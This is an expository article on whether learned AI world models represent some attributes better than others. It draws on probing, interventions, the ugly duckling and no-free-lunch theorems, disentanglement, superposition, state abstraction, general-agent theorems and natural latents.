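# Whether Learned AI World Models Privilege Some Attributes over Others

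## What a world model is and what it means to privilege an attribute

In artificial intelligence, a world model is the part of a trained system that represents the state of an environment and how that state changes. The environment can be a chessboard, a street in front of a car's camera, or the events described in a body of text. Its attributes are the properties that a system could represent, such as an object's colour, mass or position. A trained system may represent one attribute in detail, another faintly and a third not at all. The question is whether systems consistently represent some attributes better than others, and whether any such difference is due to the world, the people who train the system, or the people who later examine its internals.

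Researchers use the term "world model" in different ways. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, applied it to a whole network that compresses what an agent observes and predicts what comes next. *World Models* (2026), a survey with the same title, also ties the term to agents, and its definition includes how the agent's actions change the environment. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, counts any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, look for something inside the network that corresponds to the state of the world, and leave actions out of their definition. By that definition, a network that its builders call a world model might not contain one.

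Questions about attributes are questions about the inside of the network, and good predictions alone do not show what is there. Li and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts every next board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the move sequence in a table. Its predictions are perfect, but it would be odd to say that it has a model of the game.

### Activations and latent states

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of simple calculations called layers. A picture, for example, goes in as a list of numbers. The first layer multiplies these by stored numbers called weights, adds them up in different combinations and passes each sum through a simple function. The next layer does the same with the results, and so on to the output. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The numbers that the layers compute from each input are called activations, and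 they change with the input.

To predict over time, a model has to combine several observations. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that velocity, for example, cannot be inferred from just one. A model's latent state is the vector of activations in which it summarises what it has observed so far. In the usual notation, $z_t = \phi(h_t)$, where $z_t$ is the latent state, $h_t$ is the history of observations and actions up to time $t$, and the encoder $\phi$ is the part of the network that does the summarising. Some models carry $z_t$ forward and update it with each frame. Many video generators instead keep earlier frames available and work from those, so a researcher has to decide which activations to count as the summary.

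Zhu warns against confusing the latent state $z_t$ with $s_t$, the actual state of the environment. The actual state exists whether or not any camera picks it up, while the latent state comes from observations and can leave things out. The two need not match one-to-one.

### Why prediction can produce a model of the world

Nobody tells a predictive model that a world lies behind its data. Why should it come to represent one? The reason is that the state of the environment produces the observations. Write $h$ for the history so far, $a$ for the action, $s$ for the present state, and $s'$ and $o'$ for the next state and the next observation. For a single environment with a finite number of possible states, Zhu's expression for the ideal prediction comes down to this:

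$$P(o' \mid h, a) = \sum_{s,\, s'} P(s \mid h, a)\, P(s' \mid s, a)\, P(o' \mid s')$$

From left to right, the factors under the sum describe what the history implies about the present state, how that state changes, and what the new state looks like to an observer. For a film of a rolling ball, these are where the ball is and how fast it moves, where it will be next, and the resulting picture. A network could come close to the ideal prediction across a wide range of films by computing something like these factors. The same reasoning applies to text. If a character in a story puts her keys in a drawer and comes back for them a page later, a record of where the keys are helps to predict the words that follow.

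This shows that prediction can lead to a world model, but not that it must. The equation constrains the prediction but not the internal procedure that produces it, so the lookup table can satisfy it too. A property that never makes a difference to any observation drops out of the sum, and better prediction gives no reason to represent it. For the properties that do make a difference, the equation does not fix how much of the latent state each should occupy.

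### Four training objectives

What a model has to predict depends on its training objective, the quantity that training minimises. Four kinds recur in the literature.

- In next-token prediction the data are a sequence of symbols, called tokens, such as pieces of words or moves in a game. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the token that actually comes next, and large language models get most of their initial training this way.
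- In pixel reconstruction or generation the model has to output images, either by rebuilding a frame from a compressed version or by producing the frames that follow. In the simplest form the error is a sum over pixels, so an attribute weighs more if it affects a larger area of the picture.
- In prediction in a learned embedding space, an encoder turns each frame into a vector, called an embedding, and a predictor has to match the embedding of the next frame instead of the frame itself. The joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed, works this way.
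- In prediction of reward or value only, the model has to predict the score that an agent earns at each step (the reward) and the total it can expect from then on (the value). No other feature of the environment enters the error directly.

Proponents of JEPA argue that predicting every pixel is wasteful. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives the example of a driver, who needs to anticipate the other cars but not the position of every leaf on the roadside trees. A JEPA can ignore the leaves because it predicts the output of its own encoder, which can leave them out. But the encoder can also leave out too much. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) writes the prediction error as $\|\hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2$, the squared distance between the predicted embedding and the actual one. An encoder that maps every frame to the same vector brings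 this error to zero but is useless. Maes and colleagues prevent this failure, called collapse, by adding a second term that pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction.

Zhu notes that even an encoder that does not collapse may keep what is easy to predict and discard what matters for decisions. A child about to step off the kerb can be as hard to predict as a leaf, and the prediction error has no term for importance. This affects everything a developer builds on the encoder. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), which presents a JEPA for video, acknowledges that the capabilities of its robot-control version depend on the information the embedding space captures.

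*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a game-playing system at the opposite extreme from pixel prediction. MuZero predicts the reward, the value and the policy, meaning the move to play. Its latent state does not have to contain enough information to redraw the board or the screen, or match the true state of the game. If two positions call for the same moves and lead to the same scores, MuZero can treat them as one. A rule that merges states whose differences do not matter for a given purpose is called a state abstraction.

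Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, orders training objectives from those that stay faithful to the observation to those that keep only what a task needs. Objectives nearer the task end can still require information that those nearer the observation end do not, because Kim's propositions show that a latent state can suffice for predicting observations and still lack what an agent needs to choose well. Suppose a film briefly shows a label under one of two identical balls and never shows it again, and an agent later scores points for picking that ball. Once the label is out of view, a model trained to predict pixels can discard it but must keep the colour of the balls, while a model trained to predict value must keep the label and can discard the colour.

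### Four senses of privilege

"Privileging an attribute" can mean at least four things for a world model, and one example can distinguish them. In this example, a model receives the opening of a film of a ball rolling across a table under a lamp, and has to predict where the ball will be one second later. The ball is red or blue, and the lamp is bright or dim. In every training film, red balls roll fast and blue balls roll slowly.

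An attribute is present if researchers can recover it from the model's activations at all. The standard tool for testing this is a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen attribute from another model's activations. If a probe can predict the ball's colour in videos it was not trained on, colour is present.

An attribute's prominence is how much of the variation in the activations it accounts for. To measure this, a researcher runs many films through the model, records the activations and calculates how much of their variation the lamp, the colour or the speed accounts for. The result depends on the films. If every ball in the sample were red, colour would account for none of the variation.

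A model uses an attribute if its outputs change when its representation of that attribute changes. Researchers can test this with an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the model's activations. For example, they could overwrite the activations that encode speed with values typical of a faster ball. If the model then predicts a position further along the table, it uses speed.

One attribute has priority over another if the model follows the first when the two point to different predictions. A film of a slow red ball can test this, because the ball's colour points to a distant position and its speed to a near one. Transfer tests examine priority on new tasks, where a model may be able to use several attributes.

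The table gives one possible set of results. The figures are invented.

| Sense | Evidence | Lamp brightness | Colour | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Probe | Recoverable | Recoverable | Recoverable |
| Prominence | Share of variance in the activations | 60% | 25% | 3% |
| Use | Intervention | No change in prediction | Prediction shifts a little | Prediction shifts a lot |
| Priority | Film of a slow red ball | No bearing | Overridden | Followed |

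The entries in this table are consistent with each other. The lamp changes every pixel, so it can dominate the activations even though it has no effect on where the ball goes. Speed can account for little of the variation and still determine the model's prediction. Ranking the attributes by prominence alone would give the wrong order for predicting what the model does, and this is an easy mistake to make. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, point out that many common analyses treat variance as a stand-in for importance, including principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most.

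An attribute can also be present in a network without being used, or used without being detectable by a simple probe. Li and colleagues describe a network whose activations fall into two blocks, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$. The first block contains a world model, but the later layers use only the second. A probe would succeed on $Z_1$ but reveal nothing about how the network computes its output. Lampinen and colleagues point to homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data that stay encrypted. A system built like that would use an attribute at every step, but no simple probe would find it. Lampinen and colleagues call a pattern of activity a representation only if researchers can reliably decode the information from it and an intervention on it changes behaviour in the expected way. This standard requires both presence and use, and the lamp in the example would fail it.

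Use and priority are more closely related. A model can use several attributes at once, giving each some weight, whereas priority concerns which attribute prevails when they disagree. The training films do not determine this, because colour and speed agree in all of them and a model that relied on either would fit the data equally well. Priority instead depends on the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to extrapolate in one way rather than another when the data allow both.

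### What the trainer chooses and what the interpreter chooses

The trainer chooses the data, the objective and the architecture, and these choices affect which attributes the model privileges. If the trainer adds films of slow red balls, colour stops being a reliable guide to speed. If the model must predict the whole next frame instead of the ball's position, it also needs the brightness of the lamp. Design choices can also partly determine how prominent an attribute is. Maes and colleagues add a Gaussian term that pushes every direction of the latent space towards the same variance. To the extent that this succeeds, an attribute can gain a larger share of the variance only by spreading over more directions.

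The trainer does not freely choose everything that shapes a world model. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025), a theoretical paper, traces whether a network learns one to the interaction of the training task, the architecture and a bias towards low complexity. The trainer picks the task and the architecture directly, but a bias towards simple solutions could belong to neural networks more generally, in which case it would favour some attributes regardless of who did the training.

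The interpreter examines the finished model, and chooses which attributes to look for and with what tool. The definition that Li and colleagues propose makes both choices explicit. Let $\alpha$ be the process that turns the world into data, such as a camera, and let $f_1$ be the network up to the layer under study. Let $g$ be the probe, and let $\varphi$ be the map from the full state of the world to the attribute. The activations contain a model of the attribute if

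$$\varphi = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha,$$

that is, if the probe's reading of the activations agrees with the attribute itself, at least to a good approximation. Li and colleagues add that $\varphi$ and $g$ must both come from classes of simple functions specified beforehand. Without that limit the definition would be empty, because someone could pick any function as the probe and declare whatever it computes to be the attribute. With it, presence depends on the limit. An attribute can be absent for a linear probe and present for a small neural network.

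They also propose two checks against trivial findings. A world model counts as learned only if no comparably simple function could compute it directly from the input. Colour would probably fail this check, since a linear probe on the raw pixels can tell a red ball from a blue one. A world model counts as emergent only if no simple function could compute it from the output. The ball's predicted position would fail this check, because the task requires the network to output it.

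The interpreter's choice of attributes and probes affects the findings but not the model itself. Lampinen and colleagues worry about a "streetlight effect", in which a field concentrates on attributes that give strong signals and neglects those with weaker signals that matter just as much to behaviour. Interventions only partly solve this problem, because researchers usually intervene on attributes they have already found by other means, and a strong intervention on one attribute can mask the contribution of the others. Methods that search for features without a list of attributes, such as sparse autoencoders, remove the need to choose attributes in advance, but they have settings that the interpreter must choose.

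Researchers can isolate the trainer's influence by retraining a model with one choice changed and examining both versions with the same tool. To isolate the interpreter's influence, they can examine the same model with different tools. If an attribute is still privileged after both kinds of change, the cause is more likely to be the environment or the way neural networks learn in general.

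## Theory: whether any learner can treat all attributes alike

Results from logic, philosophy and learning theory show that no learner can treat all attributes alike. Researchers therefore have no neutral baseline to compare other models with when they look for the choices that led a model to privilege some attributes. Other results describe what a model has to represent to perform its task, and when different learners have to represent the same things.

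### Why no learner can be neutral

In 1969 Satosi Watanabe derived the ugly duckling theorem. It shows that unless some properties count for more than others, a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

A red ball, a blue ball and a blue cube are enough to prove a small case. A predicate here is any way of dividing the objects into those that have some property and those that lack it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 predicates. Two objects agree on a predicate if both have the property or both lack it.

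| The predicate is true of | Red ball and blue ball | Red ball and blue cube | Blue ball and blue cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | agree | agree | agree |
| red ball | differ | differ | agree |
| blue ball | differ | agree | differ |
| blue cube | agree | differ | differ |
| red ball, blue ball | agree | differ | differ |
| red ball, blue cube | differ | agree | differ |
| blue ball, blue cube | differ | differ | agree |
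| all three | agree | agree | agree |

Every pair of objects agrees on exactly four predicates, half of the total. Any two objects agree on exactly half of all predicates, however many objects there are. This is because once a predicate's values are set for every object except one of the two, that object's value can either match the other's or differ from it.

Logic does not determine which attributes are basic, so it cannot justify counting only attributes such as colour and shape and ignoring contrived ones. If we describe each object by whether it is red and whether it is round, the red ball differs from the blue ball in one respect and from the blue cube in two. If we replace "round" with "matched", which is true of an object that is both red and round or neither, the description loses no information, because anyone who knows whether an object is red and whether it is matched can work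 out whether it is round. But the red ball now differs from the blue ball in two respects and from the blue cube in only one.

No real network weighs all predicates equally. Its input is pixels or tokens, and some functions of that input take far fewer steps to compute than others. The theorem shows that a learner must weigh some predicates more than others, but it doesn't show which ones.

Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem about prediction in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He called a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before some future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The two words fit the evidence equally well but lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" is no reason to reject it, because which words need a date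 depends on the vocabulary one starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise.

The films of rolling balls, in which red balls are always fast and blue balls always slow, pose the same problem because "fast", "red" and "fast during training and red afterwards" fit them equally well. The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, restates this problem in terms of averages. Suppose one learner predicts from colour and another from speed. Both have seen fast red balls travel far and slow blue balls stop nearby, and must now predict what a slow red ball and a fast blue ball will do. Each new ball could travel far or stop nearby, so there are four possible outcomes.

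| Slow red ball | Fast blue ball | Correct predictions from colour | Correct predictions from speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| far | far | 1 | 1 |
| far | near | 2 | 0 |
| near | far | 0 | 2 |
| near | near | 1 | 1 |

On average, each learner gets one of the two films right, as would any other learner, but this average treats all four outcomes as equally likely. If balls obey ordinary mechanics, the third row is correct and the learner that follows speed does best. The theorem therefore allows some biases to be much better than others in the actual world, but it implies that we can't show this without assuming something about that world.

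### Ambiguity that survives unlimited data

Films of slow red balls would settle that example, but in other cases no amount of data helps. Researchers call a representation disentangled if each entry follows a single attribute, so that changing, say, an object's size changes only one entry. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled data alone cannot lead a learner to such a representation. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that this holds even with infinite data.

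Two Gaussian attributes show why. Suppose that each picture shows a disc whose size $z_1$ and brightness $z_2$ vary independently, both following a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in suitable units. Their joint density is

$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2},$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotating the axes therefore leaves it unchanged. A rotation by 45 degrees gives

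$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

These are also independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Let $g(z_1, z_2)$ be the process that draws the picture. A second process could start from $u_1$ and $u_2$, rotate back to $z_1$ and $z_2$, and then apply $g$. It would produce exactly the same pictures with the same frequencies. The attributes are size and brightness in the first process, and "large and bright" and "bright but small" in the second. A representation that disentangles one pair of attributes mixes the other pair, and no one can tell from the pictures alone which process produced them.

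Locatello and colleagues prove the theorem for two or more independent attributes with any density, not just Gaussians. One can stretch each attribute until its distribution is Gaussian, rotate, and then undo the stretching. The result has the original distribution, but every new attribute depends on every old one.

The result concerns how a representation arranges attributes, not whether it contains them. A model that stores $u_1$ and $u_2$ has kept both size and brightness, and a linear probe can recover either. But the data cannot determine whether size gets its own entry, which matters to anyone who interprets a model by reading its entries one at a time.

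In practice, a model's training method might still favour the right axes. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven data sets. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the team found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels.

World models usually learn from sequences, however, and sequences contain information that separate pictures lack. Suppose that the discs appear in films, where size hardly changes from one frame to the next and brightness flickers. Let $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ be the correlations between successive values of size and of brightness. The covariance between $u_1$ in one frame and $u_2$ in the next is then $(\rho_2 - \rho_1)/2$. If the two correlations differ, this covariance is nonzero, so $u_1$ and $u_2$ do not evolve independently, whereas size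 and brightness do. A learner that looks for independently changing attributes can therefore reject the rotated pair. It still has to assume that the true attributes change independently, and it cannot tell the two pairs apart if size and brightness change at the same rate.

*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) uses a similar strategy. It proves that hidden factors can be identified, up to simple changes in how they are expressed, under extra assumptions about how they produce the measurements. The proof also requires knowing the true number of factors, which someone interpreting a large network would not normally know.

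### What an objective requires a model to keep

A model is trained on data for a task, and the task can make some attributes necessary and others unnecessary. The theory of state abstraction describes this precisely. *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung, 2024) illustrates it with a text about objects in boxes. A reader of the text can record where each object is, or only how many objects each box holds. With the locations, the reader can work out what the boxes would contain if somebody moved a key from one to another. With only the counts, the reader can answer questions about how many objects a box holds, but not about which objects it would hold after the move.

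Let $T(s' \mid s, a)$ be the probability that action $a$ turns state $s$ into state $s'$, and let $R(s,a)$ be the reward. A state abstraction is a function $\phi$ that maps each state to an abstract state. It merges $s_1$ and $s_2$ if $\phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2)$. Li, Cao and Cheung distinguish three kinds of abstraction by what they preserve.

An abstraction preserves the dynamics if any two states that it merges have the same reward for every action and the same chance of leading to each abstract state $x$:

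$$R(s_1,a) = R(s_2,a), \qquad \sum_{s' \in \phi^{-1}(x)} T(s' \mid s_1, a) = \sum_{s' \in \phi^{-1}(x)} T(s' \mid s_2, a).$$

A state abstraction preserves the optimal action values if any two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ that it merges satisfy $Q^*(s_1,a) = Q^*(s_2,a)$ for every action $a$. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. The abstraction preserves the optimal policy if merged states have the same best action, $\pi^*(s_1) = \pi^*(s_2)$.

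A small game shows how much each of these requires. A key, a coin and a ring lie in two boxes, A and B, and a card shows whether the prize is 1 point or 5. On each turn the player can move a named object to a named box, which earns nothing, or announce how many objects are in box A, which ends the game and wins the prize if the number is right. Each turn of delay multiplies the prize by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

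Announcing the right number is worth the prize, and a wrong number is worth nothing. Any move is worth $\gamma$ times the prize, because the player can still give the right answer on the next turn. The action values therefore depend only on the prize and the number of objects in box A. The best action is to announce that number at once, whatever the prize.

Predicting how the game unfolds requires more information than the count. Suppose box A holds the key and the coin in one state, and the coin and the ring in another. The count is two in both states, but moving the key to box B leaves one object in A in the first state and two in the second, so a model that stored only the count could not predict the next count.

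| The abstraction preserves | What it must keep in this game | Number of abstract states |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Location of each object, size of the prize | 16 |
| Optimal action values | Number of objects in box A, size of the prize | 8 |
| Optimal policy | Number of objects in box A | 4 |

A network that only had to copy a perfect player could forget which object is which. Whether object identity matters also depends on the available actions. If the player could only ask for "any object" to move, the counts would be enough to predict future counts, and object identity would be unnecessary at every level.

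An abstraction can preserve the dynamics and still omit some attributes. If box A is green, and its colour affects neither the rewards nor the movement of objects, a model can drop the colour and still meet the definition. These definitions limit what a model can discard without harm, but a trained network may keep more than they require. Li, Cao and Cheung used probes to find out which level of abstraction language models keep.

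### Competition for limited capacity

A network may also lack the room to keep everything that would help it. Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and Scherlis and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, study how attributes compete for space. The starting point is a loss that gives each attribute a weight:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i I_i\,(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2\right].$$

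Here $x_i$ is the true value of attribute $i$, $\hat{x}_i$ is the value that the network reconstructs from its activations, and $I_i$ is the attribute's importance. The researcher chooses the importances in this toy setting, whereas in a world model they come from the objective. For example, pixel prediction gives more weight to attributes that affect more of the picture.

Consider a network that has to squeeze two uncorrelated attributes with mean zero into a single number, using only linear operations. The benefit of storing attribute $i$ perfectly is $v_i = I_i \operatorname{Var}(x_i)$, its importance times its variance. Let the stored number be $h = a\sqrt{I_1}\,x_1 + b\sqrt{I_2}\,x_2$, where training chooses $a$ and $b$. The best linear reconstruction from $h$ reduces the loss by

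$$\frac{a^2 v_1 \cdot v_1 + b^2 v_2 \cdot v_2}{a^2 v_1 + b^2 v_2}.$$

This is a weighted average of $v_1$ and $v_2$, so it can never exceed the larger of them. If $v_1$ is larger, the network reaches the maximum by setting $b$ to zero and ignoring the second attribute. Even if $v_1$ is 10 and $v_2$ is 9, the network stores only the first, so a small difference in what the attributes contribute to the loss determines which one is represented at all. With more attributes and $m$ numbers to store them in, the best linear network keeps the $m$ attributes with the largest $v_i$ and drops the others. It may drop an attribute because the attribute matters little or because it hardly varies in the training data.

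Networks with nonlinear steps can do better if the attributes are sparse, meaning usually zero. Suppose $x_1$ is the amount of smoke in a picture and $x_2$ the amount of snow, and most pictures contain neither. The network can store $h = x_1 - x_2$ and read a positive number as smoke and a negative number as snow. This goes wrong only when a picture contains both. Superposition is the storage of more attributes than there are dimensions, so that attributes share directions in the activations.

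Importance still affects whether sharing is worthwhile. Let each attribute be nonzero with probability $p$, independently of the other, and let its value then be uniform between 0 and 1. When both are nonzero, the network misjudges each of them by the smaller of the two values, and the expected loss is $p^2(I_1 + I_2)/6$. The alternative is to store smoke alone and always guess the average amount of snow, at a loss of $I_2(p/3 - p^2/4)$. Sharing is the better of these two codes when

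$$\frac{I_2}{I_1} > \frac{2p}{4 - 5p},$$

provided that $p$ is below 0.8. If each attribute appears in a tenth of the pictures, snow earns its place with about 6 per cent of the importance of smoke. If each appears in half of them, it needs two thirds. A network could also choose a code between these two, for instance by storing snow more faintly, so the exact thresholds apply only to this comparison.

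The same reasoning applies to attributes that a network can store with more or less precision. If an extra bit of capacity would reduce the loss more when used for smoke than for snow, moving capacity from snow to smoke improves the network. At the optimum, the last bit of capacity used for each stored attribute reduces the loss by the same amount. An attribute is not stored at all if its first bit would reduce the loss by less than that. All of these calculations describe the best possible network, which training may not reach.

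### What a general agent has to know

A narrow job lets a model drop attributes, so a broad enough job might force it to keep them all. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem of this kind. Their agent acts in an environment with finitely many states, all of which it can observe and any of which it can reach from any other. The probabilities of moving between states do not change over time. Goals are sequences of up to $n$ subgoals, or choices between such sequences, and $n$ is the depth of the goal. For every goal $\psi$ of depth at most $n$, the agent's policy $\pi$ has to satisfy

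$$P(\psi \mid \pi) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\psi \mid \pi').$$

In words, the agent's chance of success must be at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the best possible chance. Someone who can see how such an agent responds to different goals can then estimate every transition probability $P$ of the environment. For $n > 1$, the estimate $\hat{P}$ satisfies

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

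The proof works by offering the agent bets. For example, a lever might open a door with an unknown probability. The agent's first action commits it to aiming for either at most $r$ openings in ten pulls or more than $r$. If the true probability is 0.3, there is a 62 per cent chance of more than two openings but only a 35 per cent chance of more than three. An optimal agent therefore switches from "more than" to "at most" when $r$ rises from two to three, and an observer who notices the switch can put the probability near 3/10. Longer sequences of pulls give finer estimates. An agent with $\delta > 0$ may switch a little early or late, which widens the error.

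For an optimal agent and a transition with probability 0.5, the bound allows an error of 0.1 at depth 51 and 0.01 at depth 5,001. For rare transitions, the allowed error is larger relative to the probability. At depth 51, the bound for a transition with probability 0.001 is about 0.006, six times that probability. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with limited depth or imperfect success can leave rare transitions unlearned. So even a general agent may model common changes better than rare ones.

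The guarantee does not hold for short-sighted agents, whose goals must come true immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy for such goals puts no useful bound on the transition probabilities. Suppose that one button opens a door 90 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent. The agent presses the first, but it would do the same if that button worked only 30 per cent of the time. Its choice therefore shows which button is better, but not how well either works. An agent's choices reveal more when its goals take several steps, because it must weigh one sequence of uncertain events against another.

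The theorem applies to "general" agents, which must be competent at goals that can refer to any state in a given set. If the states include the colour of a door, some goals concern the colour, and the agent has to know how actions affect it. An agent that only has to open doors is not general in this sense and might know nothing about their colour. The theorem thus derives broad knowledge from broad competence, and whoever sets the goals determines which attributes the agent has to know about.

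For $\delta$ below one half, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they cannot fully observe. Even an agent to which all states look alike must know the transition probabilities, because its goals refer to the hidden states and it has to judge which outcome is more likely. Cifuentes points out that this requirement no longer holds in general if the goals refer only to what the agent observes.

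The theorem also implies little about activations. Richens and colleagues recover the transition probabilities from the agent's choices across many goals. The policy is a function of the activations, so the information must be somewhere in the network, but a simple probe may not be able to read it, and it need not account for any particular share of the activations' variance. The theorem does not show that the agent uses this information to plan.

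### When different learners must find the same attributes

The arguments so far show that a learner must have biases and that its job and capacity affect what it represents. But the choice of attributes need not be arbitrary, because the environment could favour some so strongly that very different learners would have to represent them. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which this would happen.

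Wentworth and Lorell imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each explains the connection between the parts with hidden variables, called latents, but the two may use different ones. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses. If it is, the value of her latent can be worked out from the value of his.

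There are two conditions. The first is mediation: given the latent $\Lambda$, the two parts are independent,

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

The latent then accounts for everything that $X_1$ reveals about $X_2$. The second is redundancy: each part on its own is enough to determine the latent. In the approximate version,

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \le \epsilon,$$

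where $H$ is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about $\Lambda$ after someone has seen one part. A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Someone can measure it in any sizeable chunk of the gas, which gives redundancy, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk reveal almost nothing about the details of a distant one, which gives mediation.

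The central theorem is that if Bob's latent mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, it determines any variable that is redundant across them. This is because such a variable is information that both parts share, and everything they share passes through Bob's latent. The theorem also holds approximately. If mediation fails by $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits and redundancy by $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits for each part, the remaining uncertainty about the variable given Bob's latent is at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits.

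Wentworth and Lorell give an example with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely beforehand. Someone flips the coin 1,000 times, then another 1,000, and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each batch. The two batches nearly always give the same answer, and seeing one leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other. The coin's bias mediates exactly between the batches, because the flips are independent once the bias is known. By the theorem, anyone who models the bias can work out the majority side with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

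The guarantee holds only if Alice's latent meets both conditions. Bob could use $X_1$ as his latent, since $X_1$ trivially accounts for everything it reveals about $X_2$. He could also use $X_2$. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, $X_1$ and $X_2$ must each determine it on their own, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem holds regardless of architecture, training method or human interests. If two learners both account fully for the connection between the same two parts of the world, they must have translatable variables, even if they have nothing else in common. Wentworth and Lorell also offer two intuitions, which they do not prove, for why real systems might represent natural latents directly. A natural latent carries the least information that any mediator can, so a system with limited capacity would benefit from using it for prediction. It also contains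 everything that is redundant across the parts, so a system with unreliable inputs would benefit from tracking it. These intuitions fit the evidence that separately trained networks often develop similar representations.

This is consistent with the impossibility result for disentanglement. If two pictures show a disc of the same size and brightness, the natural latent is the pair of size and brightness. The rotated pair $u_1$ and $u_2$ contains the same information, so it is an equally good natural latent. The theorem determines what information the learners share, but not which axes they use to represent it. It singles out size only if size already has a distinct role in the world, for example if the two pictures have the same disc size but unrelated brightness.

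### How far real data could meet the conditions

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate their conditions with a coin, a gas, a die and an abstract random process, but do not test them on real data. A rough calculation with film gives some idea of what a test would involve. Let $X_1$ be the first half of a film and $X_2$ the second, and suppose that the film shows a ball in one of eight equally likely colours, so the colour carries 3 bits of information.

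Redundancy is plausible for colour. If the ball is out of sight throughout a given half in 5 per cent of films, and the rest of that half gives no clue to its colour, the remaining uncertainty is $0.05 \times 3 = 0.15$ bits. The theorem's bound is then 0.3 bits for a learner whose latent mediates perfectly, which is a strong guarantee. If the ball is hidden in 50 per cent of films, the bound rises to 3 bits, which equals the original uncertainty, so the guarantee is empty. Some attributes are not redundant at all. A label that appears once, in the first half, cannot be read from the second, however much it matters to an agent later. The theorem therefore gives stronger guarantees for attributes that are visible repeatedly, such as colour, lighting and the identity of objects, than for attributes that appear only once.

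Mediation is much harder to satisfy. Colour alone cannot mediate between the halves of the film, because they also share the table, the lamp and the speed of the ball. Only all the shared attributes together could do so. The theorem still applies to colour if the other learner's latent mediates, because colour is redundant.

A trained model meets that requirement if its latent state summarises the first half so well that the full recording of that half would not improve predictions of the second. The mediation error is the number of extra bits needed when the best prediction uses the latent state instead of the full recording. In the example, the bound on colour falls below 3 bits only if this error is less than 2.7 bits. The second half of a film involves thousands of bits of detail, and if a model loses just three of the useful ones, the theorem allows that it has lost the colour. The model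 may well keep the colour for other reasons, such as the colour's importance to the loss. The theorem does not apply to a model trained only to predict rewards, because that training does not aim to account for everything the halves share.

The theorem also assumes that both learners make exactly the same predictions, and separately trained models never quite do. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) studies what happens when predictions differ slightly. A transducer has hidden states, receives actions and produces outputs with certain probabilities. Without further restrictions, two transducers can behave alike and still have structures that no approximate mapping relates, even when the behaviour is simple.

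The result is more favourable for two restricted types of transducer. In a predictive transducer, the current state, the action and the output together determine the next state. In a linear transducer, states are vectors and each step applies a linear map. Cifuentes proves that if a finite-dimensional linear transducer can produce a target behaviour, then every minimal linear transducer whose behaviour is close enough to the target has an approximate mapping to the target's minimal transducer. The error in this mapping is proportional to the difference in behaviour. A similar result holds for predictive transducers under mild extra conditions.

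Whether neural networks contain structures of these types is an empirical question. Cifuentes cites experiments that found predictive structures but knows of none that found linear ones. Minimal linear models are unique only up to an invertible linear change of coordinates. Such a change can stretch the direction that encodes speed and shrink the one that encodes colour without altering any prediction, so two models can share all their structure and still differ in which attribute is prominent.

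## Networks trained to compute several attributes equally well

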